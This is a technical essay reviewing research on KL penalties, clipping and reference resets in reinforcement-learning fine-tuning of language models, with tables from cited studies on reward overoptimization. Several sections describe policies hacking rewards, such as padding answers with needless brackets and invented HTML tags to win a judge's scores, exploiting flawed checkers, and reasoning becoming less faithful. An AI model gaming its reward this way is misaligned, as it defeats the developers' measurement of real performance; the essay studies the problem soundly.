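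The reward changes during training if developers retrain the reward model. In GRPO, its scale changes even if they don't, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which varies. When 1 answer in 16 is correct, the gap in advantage between a correct and an incorrect answer is about 4.1, and when 8 in 16 are correct, it is 2. The same settings therefore tilt the policy toward correct answers about twice as strongly on the harder prompt.

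Full expressiveness is the least realistic assumption for rare answers. Shu and colleagues compare two ways of drawing the same number of samples: taking all of them from the starting policy, or taking some after each exact round. Suppose an answer has a starting probability of one in a million and scores 0.2 above everything else, with β = 0.1. It has a 0.7% chance of appearing among 7,000 samples from the starting policy, but is practically certain to appear with 1,000 samples in each of seven rounds. Shu and colleagues describe this as a gain in finding useful answers, but their theorem depends only on the score, so it applies equally to answers that the reward model overrates.

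An exact round, however, raises the answer's probability even if the policy has never sampled it. A real update learns only from sampled answers, so a rare exploit may stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly once a batch contains it. The identity shows which direction the policy moves under a fixed reward, but it is a poor guide to the timing.

### Penalizing both distances

Nothing prevents an algorithm from penalizing the distance from the previous policy and the distance from the starting policy together. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, do so for conversations with several turns. They use *mirror descent*, a family of methods that improves a policy while penalizing its divergence from the previous one. At each turn, the new policy maximizes

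η · E_π[Q] − αη · KL(π‖π_0) − (1−αη) · KL(π‖π_prev)

Q is the expected score of the conversation after a given reply, minus the penalties still to come. The step size is η, and α is the price of distance from the starting policy. The solution is

π_new ∝ π_0^(αη) · π_prev^(1−αη) · exp(ηQ)

Each round moves the policy's log-probabilities a fraction αη of the way back to those of the starting policy, then shifts the policy toward high scores.

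For a single answer with a fixed reward, Q differs from r only by a constant, and the long-run behavior is easy to work out. Write the policy as π_0 · exp(a·r), rescaled, so that the number a measures how far it has tilted. One round changes a to

(1−αη) · a + η

If α is zero, a grows by η every round without limit, which is the β/K identity with β = 1/η. If α is positive, a rises quickly at first and then levels off at 1/α. The final policy is then π_0 · exp(r/α), which is the optimum under the total-distance penalty alone. The per-step penalty affects only how long the policy takes to reach it.

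With η = 1 and α = 0.1, the tilt in the example of three answers is 4.1 after 5 rounds and 9.9 after 50, and it never exceeds 10. Trick answers make up 1.8% of the output after both 50 and 500 rounds, compared with 98.7% after 50 rounds with the per-round penalty alone. The true reward settles at 0.64. But the total-distance penalty has to be strong enough. With α = 0.02, the tilt levels off at 50, and the final policy matches the last row of the earlier table.

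Lang and colleagues prove convergence for the multi-turn case too. When the reward is a fixed model learned from comparisons and the step sizes shrink on a set schedule, the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of rounds. The optimal policy here is the best one under the learned reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy under the true reward.

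In their experiments with language models, they left out the penalty on distance from the previous policy for simplicity and efficiency. They argued that the penalty on distance from the fixed reference already kept training stable, though they expected the omitted penalty to help. Many recent recipes for reasoning models instead keep only the per-update limit. In the idealized case, dropping the per-update penalty changes how fast the policy converges, while dropping the reference penalty changes which policy it converges to.

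### Moving the reference now and then

Some developers keep the total-distance penalty but periodically replace its reference policy with the current policy. Between these *reference resets*, the penalty works as the last section described. At each reset, the measured distance drops to zero and the policy can move away again. The more often developers reset the reference, the more the penalty acts like a per-update limit, which it becomes if they reset after every round.

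*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a run that reset the reference model every 400 steps. Its first model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. If training had reached the optimum in each period, the equivalent coefficient for a penalty toward the original model would have been 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. Training probably didn't get that far, but even 0.001 was a twentieth of the larger values that worked well for InstructGPT, which used a different reward scale.

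Three policies of different ages were in use at any time. Each batch of 8,192 answers supplied 16 updates, so the rollout policy was at most 15 updates old. The reference policy was up to 400 updates old, and the original model was no longer used after the first reset. DeepSeek says it updated the reference periodically because a policy trained for thousands of steps can move far from its first reference, and to balance exploration against stability.

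DeepSeek also limited the number of training steps that used learned rewards. R1-Zero's rewards came from rules, such as checking an answer against a known one, because DeepSeek had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. In R1's last reinforcement learning stage, preference-based rewards were active only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, more steps with that signal may lead to reward hacking. Limiting the number of updates in this way is consistent with the identity, though DeepSeek doesn't derive the limit from it.

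Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), a 2025 method for long runs on reasoning tasks, resets the reference policy because training stalls otherwise. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the KL from a fixed reference keeps growing until the penalty dominates the objective, typically after a few hundred steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports the same problem and remedy. It replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and also restarts the optimizer, whose stored averages of past gradients would otherwise carry over.

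The stall may simply be the intended effect of the penalty. At the optimum for a given β, the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel, and progress stops. A reset brings the penalty's gradient to zero, so the policy can continue toward the optimum for β/2, then β/3 after the next reset, and so on. Developers want this when an accurate checker supplies the reward, but if the reward has errors, the reset also removes the penalty's restraint on learning from them. *Scaling Up RL* itself lists reducing overfitting to "spurious reward signals" among the benefits of the penalty.

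### Resets without a reward model

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applied resets to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without using a reward model or sampling from the policy. Its loss depends on how much more likely each answer is under the policy than under a reference policy.

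A known defect of DPO in practice is that training often makes both answers in a pair less likely and shifts the lost probability to answers outside the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this pattern persists because the loss flattens as the policy moves away from the reference. Updating the reference restores the curvature of the loss, which may let the policy change direction.

The reference can be updated in two ways. A *hard* update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps, and τ = 512 worked well among values from 32 to 1,024. A *soft* update blends the weights after every step, taking a share α from the current policy and 1−α from the old reference, and it worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6. At these values of α, the reference trails the policy by less than one step on average if the weights move steadily. The soft update is therefore close to limiting only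 the change in each step, whereas the hard update with τ = 512 lets the policy move for hundreds of steps before the reference is updated.

Resets raised the win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on summarization by 8.4% over ordinary DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured the KL from the original policy and found that, at equal KL, models trained with resets scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. They reasonably conclude that moving away from the original policy "is not inherently bad" if quality improves.

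### The TL;DR experiment

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resets in a setting where the β/K identity gives a clear prediction. The task was TL;DR, summarizing Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, standing in for human judgment, labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries from each starting policy. The researchers trained a smaller reward model on those labels, then trained policies against it with a variant of GRPO.

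They took only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The runs with resets replaced the reference every 200 gradient steps. The researchers tuned β separately for each method, and the values they searched were much higher with resets (0.2 to 0.4 for Pythia 1B) than with a fixed reference (0.03 to 0.08). The win rate is the share of summaries that the gold model scored above a reference summary:

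| Model | Starting policy | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the GRPO win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the models and made no real difference for Qwen 1.5B. Pythia 1B with resets beat the larger Pythia 2.8B with a fixed reference. Qwen 1.5B had already reached 82.5% with the fixed penalty, so there may have been less overoptimization for resets to prevent.

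In DPO, resets changed the win rate by less than 2 points in either direction, a much weaker effect than Gorbatovski and colleagues found on the same kind of task. The two papers used different judges and mostly different models, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets mainly help a policy avoid errors in a reward model, and DPO doesn't have one.

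### Why the identity does not predict the gain

If every period reached its optimum, k periods with coefficient β would produce the same policy as a single run with a fixed reference and coefficient β/k, so resets would be equivalent to lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues compared gold scores at each distance from the starting policy for Pythia 1B, and none of the fixed β values they tested matched the resets.

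They also lowered β on a schedule, using β in the first period, β/2 in the second and β/3 in the third, while keeping the starting policy as the reference. In theory, this run has the same optimum as the run with resets in every period. It did better than any constant β but worse than the run with resets.

A third comparison matched β = 0.3 with resets against a fixed β = 0.06, which the identity makes equivalent after five periods. At step 1,200, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold score. (Strictly, step 1,200 is the end of the sixth period, for which the equivalent value is 0.05, so the match is approximate.)

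Identical policies would earn identical gold scores, so the identity has an indirect implication for those scores, although Ackermann and colleagues remark that it doesn't address the true reward. The gap in gold scores therefore means that the policies differed and that at least one of the idealized assumptions failed. Incomplete optimization is an obvious candidate, since both methods had a limited number of gradient steps. Another is the penalty itself, because the researchers put the KL estimate in the loss, where GRPO's usual k3 estimator pulls too weakly on a policy far from its reference. Resets keep the reference close, where k3 is nearly correct. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the researchers' preferred explanation.

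### Flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues base their explanation on the shape of the reward around the policy. An optimum is *flat* if small changes to the weights barely lower the proxy reward, and *sharp* if they lower it a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be sharp. For example, a judge model might give full marks to a wrong answer with a particular arrangement of brackets, and low marks to nearly the same answer without them.

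The argument starts from a link between weights and outputs. Near a flat optimum, under certain smoothness conditions, similar answers get similar proxy scores. Suppose the true reward also changes only gradually, by at most L per unit of distance between answers. If two answers are within a distance d of each other and their proxy scores differ by more than g, where g is larger than L·d, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Let P be the share of such pairs among the policy's answers, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a predicted preference. The reward model's prediction loss then exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

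2 · ( σ(g) − σ(L·d) )² · P

With g = 2, L·d = 0.5 and 10% of pairs affected, the excess is at least 0.013. A policy that avoids sharp regions has a smaller P, which removes this source of error.

Resets help because, late in each period, the policy reaches a region where the reward model is more accurate. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient and the proxy reward both rose quickly after each reset. Once the reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank, and both the sharpness and the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's current answers fell with it. The next period started from this region, and the new reference kept the policy near it. Ackermann and colleagues say that lowering β with the old reference failed because nothing held the policy near such a region. Longer periods also gave better gold scores at a given KL, as expected from this explanation, but 400 steps per period took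 too much compute.

This account is plausible and supported by measurements, and it suggests that a policy's route can matter as much as how far it moves. However, the proof applies to policies that output continuous values with Gaussian noise, and it needs a measure of distance between answers, which is hard to define for text. It also covers only sharp errors. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward could be both flat and wrong, and that favoring flat regions could then cause reward hacking, although they didn't observe this. For example, a reward model might overrate every flattering answer by a similar amount. Slight changes of wording would then leave the score just as high, the gradient would shrink as flattering answers became dominant, and each reset would make a more flattering policy the new reference.

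## Experiments on overoptimization under each limit

The mathematics shows how far a policy could drift under a per-update limit, but a real policy might drift less, or drift somewhere harmless. An experiment can test this for a particular task if it meets two conditions. It must measure the true reward separately from the training score, and it must vary either the per-update limit or the limit on total drift while holding the other fixed. Most published comparisons meet only one of these conditions.

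### Clipping without a penalty

The clearest test of PPO's per-update limit on its own is still the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues. They set the clipping parameter to 0.2 throughout and used a KL penalty in only one set of runs. In the other runs, only clipping and the learning rate limited how far the policy moved.

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then trained GPT-3 policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters to maximize a proxy's score. They also scored the policies' answers with the gold model but didn't use those scores to train the policies.

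The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with a formula in d, the square root of the KL from the starting policy:

gold score ≈ d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger d. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula returns to zero, the starting policy's score, at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. For example, a run that peaks at 20 nats loses its whole gain by about 148 nats.

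Without a penalty, KL from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it does when successive updates point the same way. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. Its KL is ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000. PPO reached a far higher KL for the same improvement.

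Yet the gold score also rose and then fell under best-of-n, which makes no updates. Strong enough selection by an imperfect score is therefore sufficient for overoptimization, even without the overly large updates and out-of-date samples that per-update limits were built to address.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from the best-of-n experiments, illustrates this. Among 10 answers, a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also gave it a good score (0.48). Among 100, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Among 30,000, its top choice was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model's scores can therefore be wrong too, and the experiments don't measure how far they differ from what people want.

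Gao and colleagues expected that the fall in gold score came mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, though they did not test this directly. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

A clipping range of 0.2 did not prevent overoptimization in these runs. Every PPO run used the same range, so it is harder to tell how much clipping helped. A tighter range might have moved the peak to a different KL, or it might only have made the policy take longer to reach the same peak.

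### A penalty compared with stopping early

In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues used a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each and added a KL penalty toward the starting policy at several strengths. With the stronger penalties, KL leveled off instead of growing. But at any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty held the policy at a KL and gold score that an unpenalized run passes through, so they described its effect as equivalent to stopping the run early.

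The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so the researchers left it out of their other experiments. They noted that PPO already implicitly penalizes distance from a recent policy, which slows the policy's drift from the starting policy. They did not know why this indirect effect appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

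The experiment doesn't show that a per-update limit protects better than a total-distance penalty. The penalized runs also used clipping, so the comparison is between clipping alone and clipping with a penalty. The larger gap between proxy and gold scores also came from a higher proxy score, not a lower gold score, so the penalty didn't make the policy's answers worse.

A total-distance penalty should raise the proxy score somewhat, because the optimal policy under the penalty has the highest proxy reward attainable at its KL. The penalty discourages changes that add distance without adding reward, and training without a penalty does not. This doesn't explain why the extra proxy reward apparently wasn't real, when some of it should have been.

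In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that if the proxy scores differ at the same KL, then early stopping and a penalty produce different policies that just happen to get the same gold score. The reader also expected the gold scores to differ if the proxy were very good. Its scores would nearly match the gold model's, so a method that gets more proxy reward per nat would also get more gold reward. Gao and colleagues guessed in reply that penalized runs need many more steps to reach a given KL, and that the extra steps might exploit the proxy further.

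Another reader asked whether the researchers had quantified the equivalence between early stopping and the penalty. They had judged it from overlapping gold-score curves and had not measured how far an early-stopped policy was from a penalized one. They had seen the result recur in other environments but fail with other hyperparameters, and they were less confident in it than in the rest of the paper.

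Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues in 2026 suggest that the equivalence isn't general. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano labeled pairs of answers for training a reward model and later judged the trained policies. The researchers ended every run early according to its win rate on the training prompts, whether or not it had a penalty, and searched for the best penalty strength. The table gives the share of answers that the judge preferred to a reference answer:

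| Qwen 2.5 model | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Runs that stopped at a good point without a penalty had win rates 4 to 9 percentage points lower than penalized runs, which suggests that the penalty does more than halt the policy at a good point. The exact gaps are uncertain, partly because the search tried up to five penalty strengths, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well. The win rate with a penalty also varied between 25.1% and 38.5% when the researchers repeated the 1.5B experiment with new starting policies and reward models.

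The two studies also differ in whether clipping was active. Gao and colleagues used clipping in all their PPO runs, whereas Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping could have no effect. Perhaps a penalty adds less when clipping already slows the policy down. But the models, reward models and training methods also differed, and nobody has isolated the cause.

### Accurate and hackable rewards on the same task

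Whether a total-distance penalty helps should depend on what the reward gets wrong. Ackermann and colleagues tested two rewards on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The first used a rule to compare the final answer with the correct one. The second used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to score the policy's response from 1 to 5 for correctness, given the problem and the correct solution. Both also gave some reward for following the required format.

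They trained with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with *gradient regularization*, which steers training away from the sharp optima described in the last section. True accuracy on test problems was:

| Reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
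| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The bottom row shows the largest contrast. The 1.5B model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems when trained against the judge without a penalty, but improved by 18 points with one. In an unpenalized run with the 0.5B model, the judge's score climbed steeply while true accuracy peaked early, and the policy began to fill its answers with needless brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge gave these answers high scores even though it had access to the correct solution.

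For the 0.5B model, the penalty made little difference under the judge. The results averaged 20.7% and 24.2% over three runs, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 1.7 points.

With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and the larger model's by almost nothing. This is probably because the smaller model (0.5B) started at 3.0% and had to change a great deal to become accurate. A weaker penalty might have lowered accuracy less. The researchers did not tune β for the maths experiments and used 0.05, based on their earlier work with reward models.

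Gradient regularization gave the highest accuracy in all four rows, although it doesn't penalize distance from either the rollout policy or the starting policy. So keeping a policy near its start is one way of protecting it from a bad reward, and on this task it was not the best one. (The runs with gradient regularization also used a somewhat higher learning rate, which had worked better for that method.)

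These runs also made one update per batch, so clipping was inactive, and the 1.9% is not evidence that it failed. The learning rate and a cap on the gradient's length limited each update. The experiment isolates the effect of a total-distance penalty and doesn't test what clipping would have done if each batch had been used for several updates.

Policies can do better without KL regularization if the reward model is improved. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to be pessimistic about answers unlike its training data. Under the ordinary reward model, policies trained with KL regularization did much better than those trained without it. Under the pessimistic one, the unregularized policy did better, even though it ended far from the reference policy. Distance hurt only when the reward was unreliable, which matches the GSM8K results with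 the judge and the answer key.

### A penalty that preserves the starting policy's errors

A penalty can also stop training from removing bad answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this in a setting small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. Their policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single-digit numbers. For each of 64 problems, a checker accepted the correct product and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

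The experiments measured the *hack fraction*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over problems. It was about 0.13 before training. When each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced it to about 0.025, because the problems share one set of weights. If the checker accepts "37" on one problem and rejects it on 63 others, each rejection makes "37" less likely, and some of that change carries over to the problem where it would earn a reward. In a test of this explanation, every problem had its own copy of the network, and the number of problems on which a wrong answer was acceptable then made almost no difference.

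A KL penalty works against this correction because it pulls the policy back toward the starting ratio of wrong to right answers among those accepted. As Li and colleagues raised β to 0.3, the hack fraction returned to its starting level and true accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

At the other extreme, the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, and nothing in the reward discouraged it. Training with GRPO then increased the hack fraction by 0.66. Staying near the starting policy would have been much better. A penalty helps when the starting policy's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would otherwise reach. Developers usually can't tell in advance whether this is the case.

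This is a toy model, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its supervised training data instead of letting the policy discover them. In June 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that far larger models trained on coding tasks learned to exploit flawed tests with or without a KL penalty, and that the penalty made their stated reasoning a less faithful account of what they did.

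### Experiments that vary the per-update limit

None of the comparisons above changes only the per-update limit. A full test would run all four combinations of the per-update limit and the limit on total drift, with each either present or absent. It would also reuse batches so that clipping matters, and track a gold reward against distance from the starting policy. No published study appears to do all of this.

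The closest is Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. They replaced clipping with a quadratic penalty on the probability ratio r. For a token with advantage A, the objective becomes

r·A − |A|/(2ε) · (r − 1)²

With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the gradient with respect to r is 1 at r = 1, as with clipping. It shrinks to 0.5 at r = 1.1 and to zero at r = 1.2. At r = 1.3 it is −0.5, which pushes the ratio back toward 1, whereas clipping would give a gradient of zero. The quadratic rule therefore restrains the policy inside the clipping range as well as outside it.

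They trained Llama3-8B against a learned reward model under each of the two rules, both with their training software's default KL penalty and without one. The baseline algorithm was RLOO, which measures each answer's advantage against the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The first two columns come from AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers with reference answers. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the last column averages six tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

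| Per-update rule | KL penalty | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | IFEval | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clipping | Default | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| Clipping | None | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Quadratic | Default | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Quadratic | None | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

Changing the per-update rule mattered more than removing the KL penalty. On IFEval, the quadratic rule scored 9 to 10 points higher than clipping, while removing the penalty lowered scores by 1 to 3 points. The clipped policies' answers grew longer as their reward rose, and most of their apparent advantage over the starting policy disappeared once the judge corrected for length. Answers under the quadratic rule stayed about the same length. The penalty had its largest effect on GSM8K, where removing it from the clipped runs lowered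 the score from 81.3 to 68.3. That drop accounts for most of the difference in average score between the clipped runs with and without the penalty.

This is the best evidence so far that the choice of per-update rule can affect how much a policy exploits its reward model. However, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off under clipping, while it rose slowly and steadily under the quadratic rule. The policies trained with the quadratic rule may therefore have moved less by the time training ended, in which case a longer run would lead to the same exploitation. Checking this requires the KL from the starting policy, but Çağatan and colleagues plotted the KL between consecutive updates. They also note that frontier models train for much longer and that they could not test the method at that scale.

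The study also compares two per-update limits with each other but has no condition without such a limit. It tests the KL penalty only at its default strength and at zero, and a stronger penalty might have had a larger effect.

Their experiments on maths problems show that a per-update limit can serve its purpose of keeping training stable when batches are reused. They used an automatic answer check and no KL penalty, and made between 1 and 16 passes over each batch. Clipped training generally became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations, while the quadratic rule usually kept training stable for longer. With a single pass and one update per batch, the two rules are equivalent. Final accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was similar wherever training had not collapsed. Stale samples caused the instability and collapse, so a better reward would not have prevented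 them.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, changed both limits at once. They argue that clipping and a KL penalty come into conflict as training goes on. The policy has to stay close to the rollout policy and to the starting policy, and the region that satisfies both gets smaller as the two move apart. They replaced the usual penalty with a weighted pair:

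β · ( α · KL(π‖π_0) + (1−α) · KL(π‖π_old) )

On a dataset of requests for help, a 72-billion-parameter judge model rated the answers of ordinary PPO above those of the starting policy 80.9% of the time. The figure was 88.4% for the paired penalty without clipping and 90.4% with clipping.

The last two numbers compare versions with and without clipping, and they differ by only 2 points. Both versions already had a penalty on distance from the rollout policy, so this difference measures what clipping adds to another per-update limit. The improvement over ordinary PPO is harder to attribute because the paired penalty also weakens the pull toward the starting policy. At a given β, it puts a weight of only αβ on distance from the starting policy, and in the idealized case this weaker penalty determines the final policy, as with the mirror-descent method of the last section. With α = 0.5, the long-run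 pull toward the starting policy is half as strong.

He and colleagues partly address this by comparing policies at the same KL from the starting policy, where both versions of the paired penalty earned more reward than PPO. Gao and colleagues showed with gold scores that a higher reward at a given KL does not guarantee better answers, although here the judge's preferences agreed with the rewards. For the present question, the result mostly suggests that the PPO baseline kept the policy too close to its start.

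Li and colleagues repeated the toy multiplication task at several learning rates. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, training with a learning rate of 0.001 raised the hack fraction by about 0.03 on average, which was within the margin of error, while training at 0.003 raised it by 0.60. Smaller steps thus led to a different mix of accepted answers, but both policies earned nearly the maximum reward from the checker, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

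The pattern was similar when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. The hack fraction fell in all ten runs at each of the three lowest learning rates and rose in all ten at each of the two highest. Step size can therefore influence whether a policy exploits its checker, which is more than the idealized theory would predict. But every run took 400 steps, so a lower learning rate also reduced the total distance the weights could travel. The experiment does not show whether smaller steps would still have helped if the policy had taken proportionally more of them.

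## Whether training on the model's own samples keeps it close to the start

The strongest argument that drift stays modest without a total-distance penalty is that reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own recent answers (*on-policy* data), which tend to be likely under the policy already. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains on text from people or other models. If reinforcement learning mostly reweights what the policy already does, the policy might learn a new task while changing little else.

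### The nearest solution

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that among the policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning tends to find the one closest in KL to the starting policy. The proof covers rewards of 0 or 1 and treats training as two alternating steps.

The first step takes the policy's own answers and discards those with a reward of 0. Dividing the remaining answers' probabilities by their total, p, gives a distribution in which every answer earns the reward. This distribution has a KL divergence of −ln p from the policy, the smallest possible for a distribution that always earns the reward. The second step fits the policy to this distribution, and a policy-gradient update moves in the direction of that fit. Repeating the two steps leads to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_0) among those that always earn the reward, provided such a policy exists, the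 fitting errors have a finite sum, and the set of possible policies has a suitable shape. The set of policies a neural network can represent generally doesn't have that shape, so Shenfeld and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

This result does not depend on step size. A policy that can represent any distribution reaches the nearest solution in one exact step, however far away that solution is.

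One study tested this idea by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. As these models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier skills.

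The paper also includes a toy experiment, because language-model runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times to convergence. A small network was trained to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many answers were correct. It had already been trained to classify clothing, and forgetting was measured as lost accuracy on that task. A quadratic function of KL(π_0‖π), measured on the digits, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 under both training methods. No measure of weight change had an R² above 0.58. In the language models, the fit with KL was weaker (R² = 0.71).

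Two further tests support the explanation. In the toy task, SFT on labels drawn from the nearest correct distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that differed in whether they used the model's own samples and whether they learned from wrong answers. GRPO and a simpler method that learned only from the model's correct answers gave similar results. At the same accuracy, both stayed closer to the starting model in KL than the two methods that used fixed data.

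### Why fresh samples help

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT raised its score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering the average.

One explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT involves *modes*, the peaks of a probability distribution. In a simulation where the policy had a single peak, SFT forgot slightly less. One might expect this, because SFT's loss penalizes a policy for missing anything in the data, whereas reinforcement learning lets it concentrate on a few good answers. When the policy had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one nearer the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second peak to its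 target and left the first largely unchanged, while SFT drew probability away from the first. Reinforcement learning began to forget too when the target was farther from the second peak. Language models presumably resemble the case with two peaks.

One of their baselines is hard to reconcile with the theorem. It used SFT to train on correct answers sampled from the starting policy, which is exactly the filtered distribution that the theorem identifies as nearest. Yet on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, this method moved two small models about 800 and 900 nats from their starting policies, compared with 71 and 35 for GRPO. A likely reason is that repeated training on a few saved answers makes those particular texts much more probable, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling new ones.

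Even 35 to 71 nats is a large drift, and these GRPO runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.05. On the other two tasks, the same models ended between 0.4 and 4.1 nats from their starting policies. The models forgot little on all three tasks, so a policy can keep its old skills and still drift far on the task it is learning. Across all runs with these two models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52.

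Both papers measured KL with the starting policy as the first argument. That order works well for measuring forgetting, because KL rises when the policy stops giving answers it used to give, but it barely rises when the policy picks up new behavior, as the comparison of KL estimators showed.

### How far away the nearest solution can be

The theorem does not limit how far the policy can move from the start. The nearest policy that always earns the reward is −ln p nats away, where p is the starting policy's success rate. That distance is 0.7 nats if the starting policy succeeds half the time, 4.6 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 13.8 if it succeeds once in a million. If p is below about 14%, the distance exceeds 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how common a fault can become.

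With rewards of 0 or 1, a prompt stops moving the policy once every answer to it earns the reward. This may be why drift sometimes levels off without a penalty. In a GRPO run that Lambert shows, on a 7-billion-parameter model with no KL penalty (β = 0), the KL to the starting model rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes while the reward climbed.

A learned reward model usually gives every answer a slightly different score, so a prompt may have a single highest-scoring answer. In that case only one policy maximizes the reward, and it is the nearest optimum only because there is no other, however strange its answer is. GRPO's rescaling also turns tiny differences in score into full-sized advantages. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a policy to stay close to the start under the kind of reward used in the overoptimization experiments, where KL kept growing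 without a penalty.

### The nearest solution under a flawed checker

In both papers, the reward checked for success on the task the researchers cared about. With a flawed checker, the accepted answers include exploits, and the nearest solution keeps their starting proportion, as the optimum under a KL penalty does. Suppose that on a hard prompt the starting policy answers correctly 1% of the time, uses an exploit that the checker accepts 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. Three policies that always pass are:

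| Policy | Exploits | Correct answers | KL(π‖π_0) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest solution | 67% | 33% | 3.5 |
| Only exploits | 100% | 0% | 3.9 |
| Only correct answers | 0% | 100% | 4.6 |

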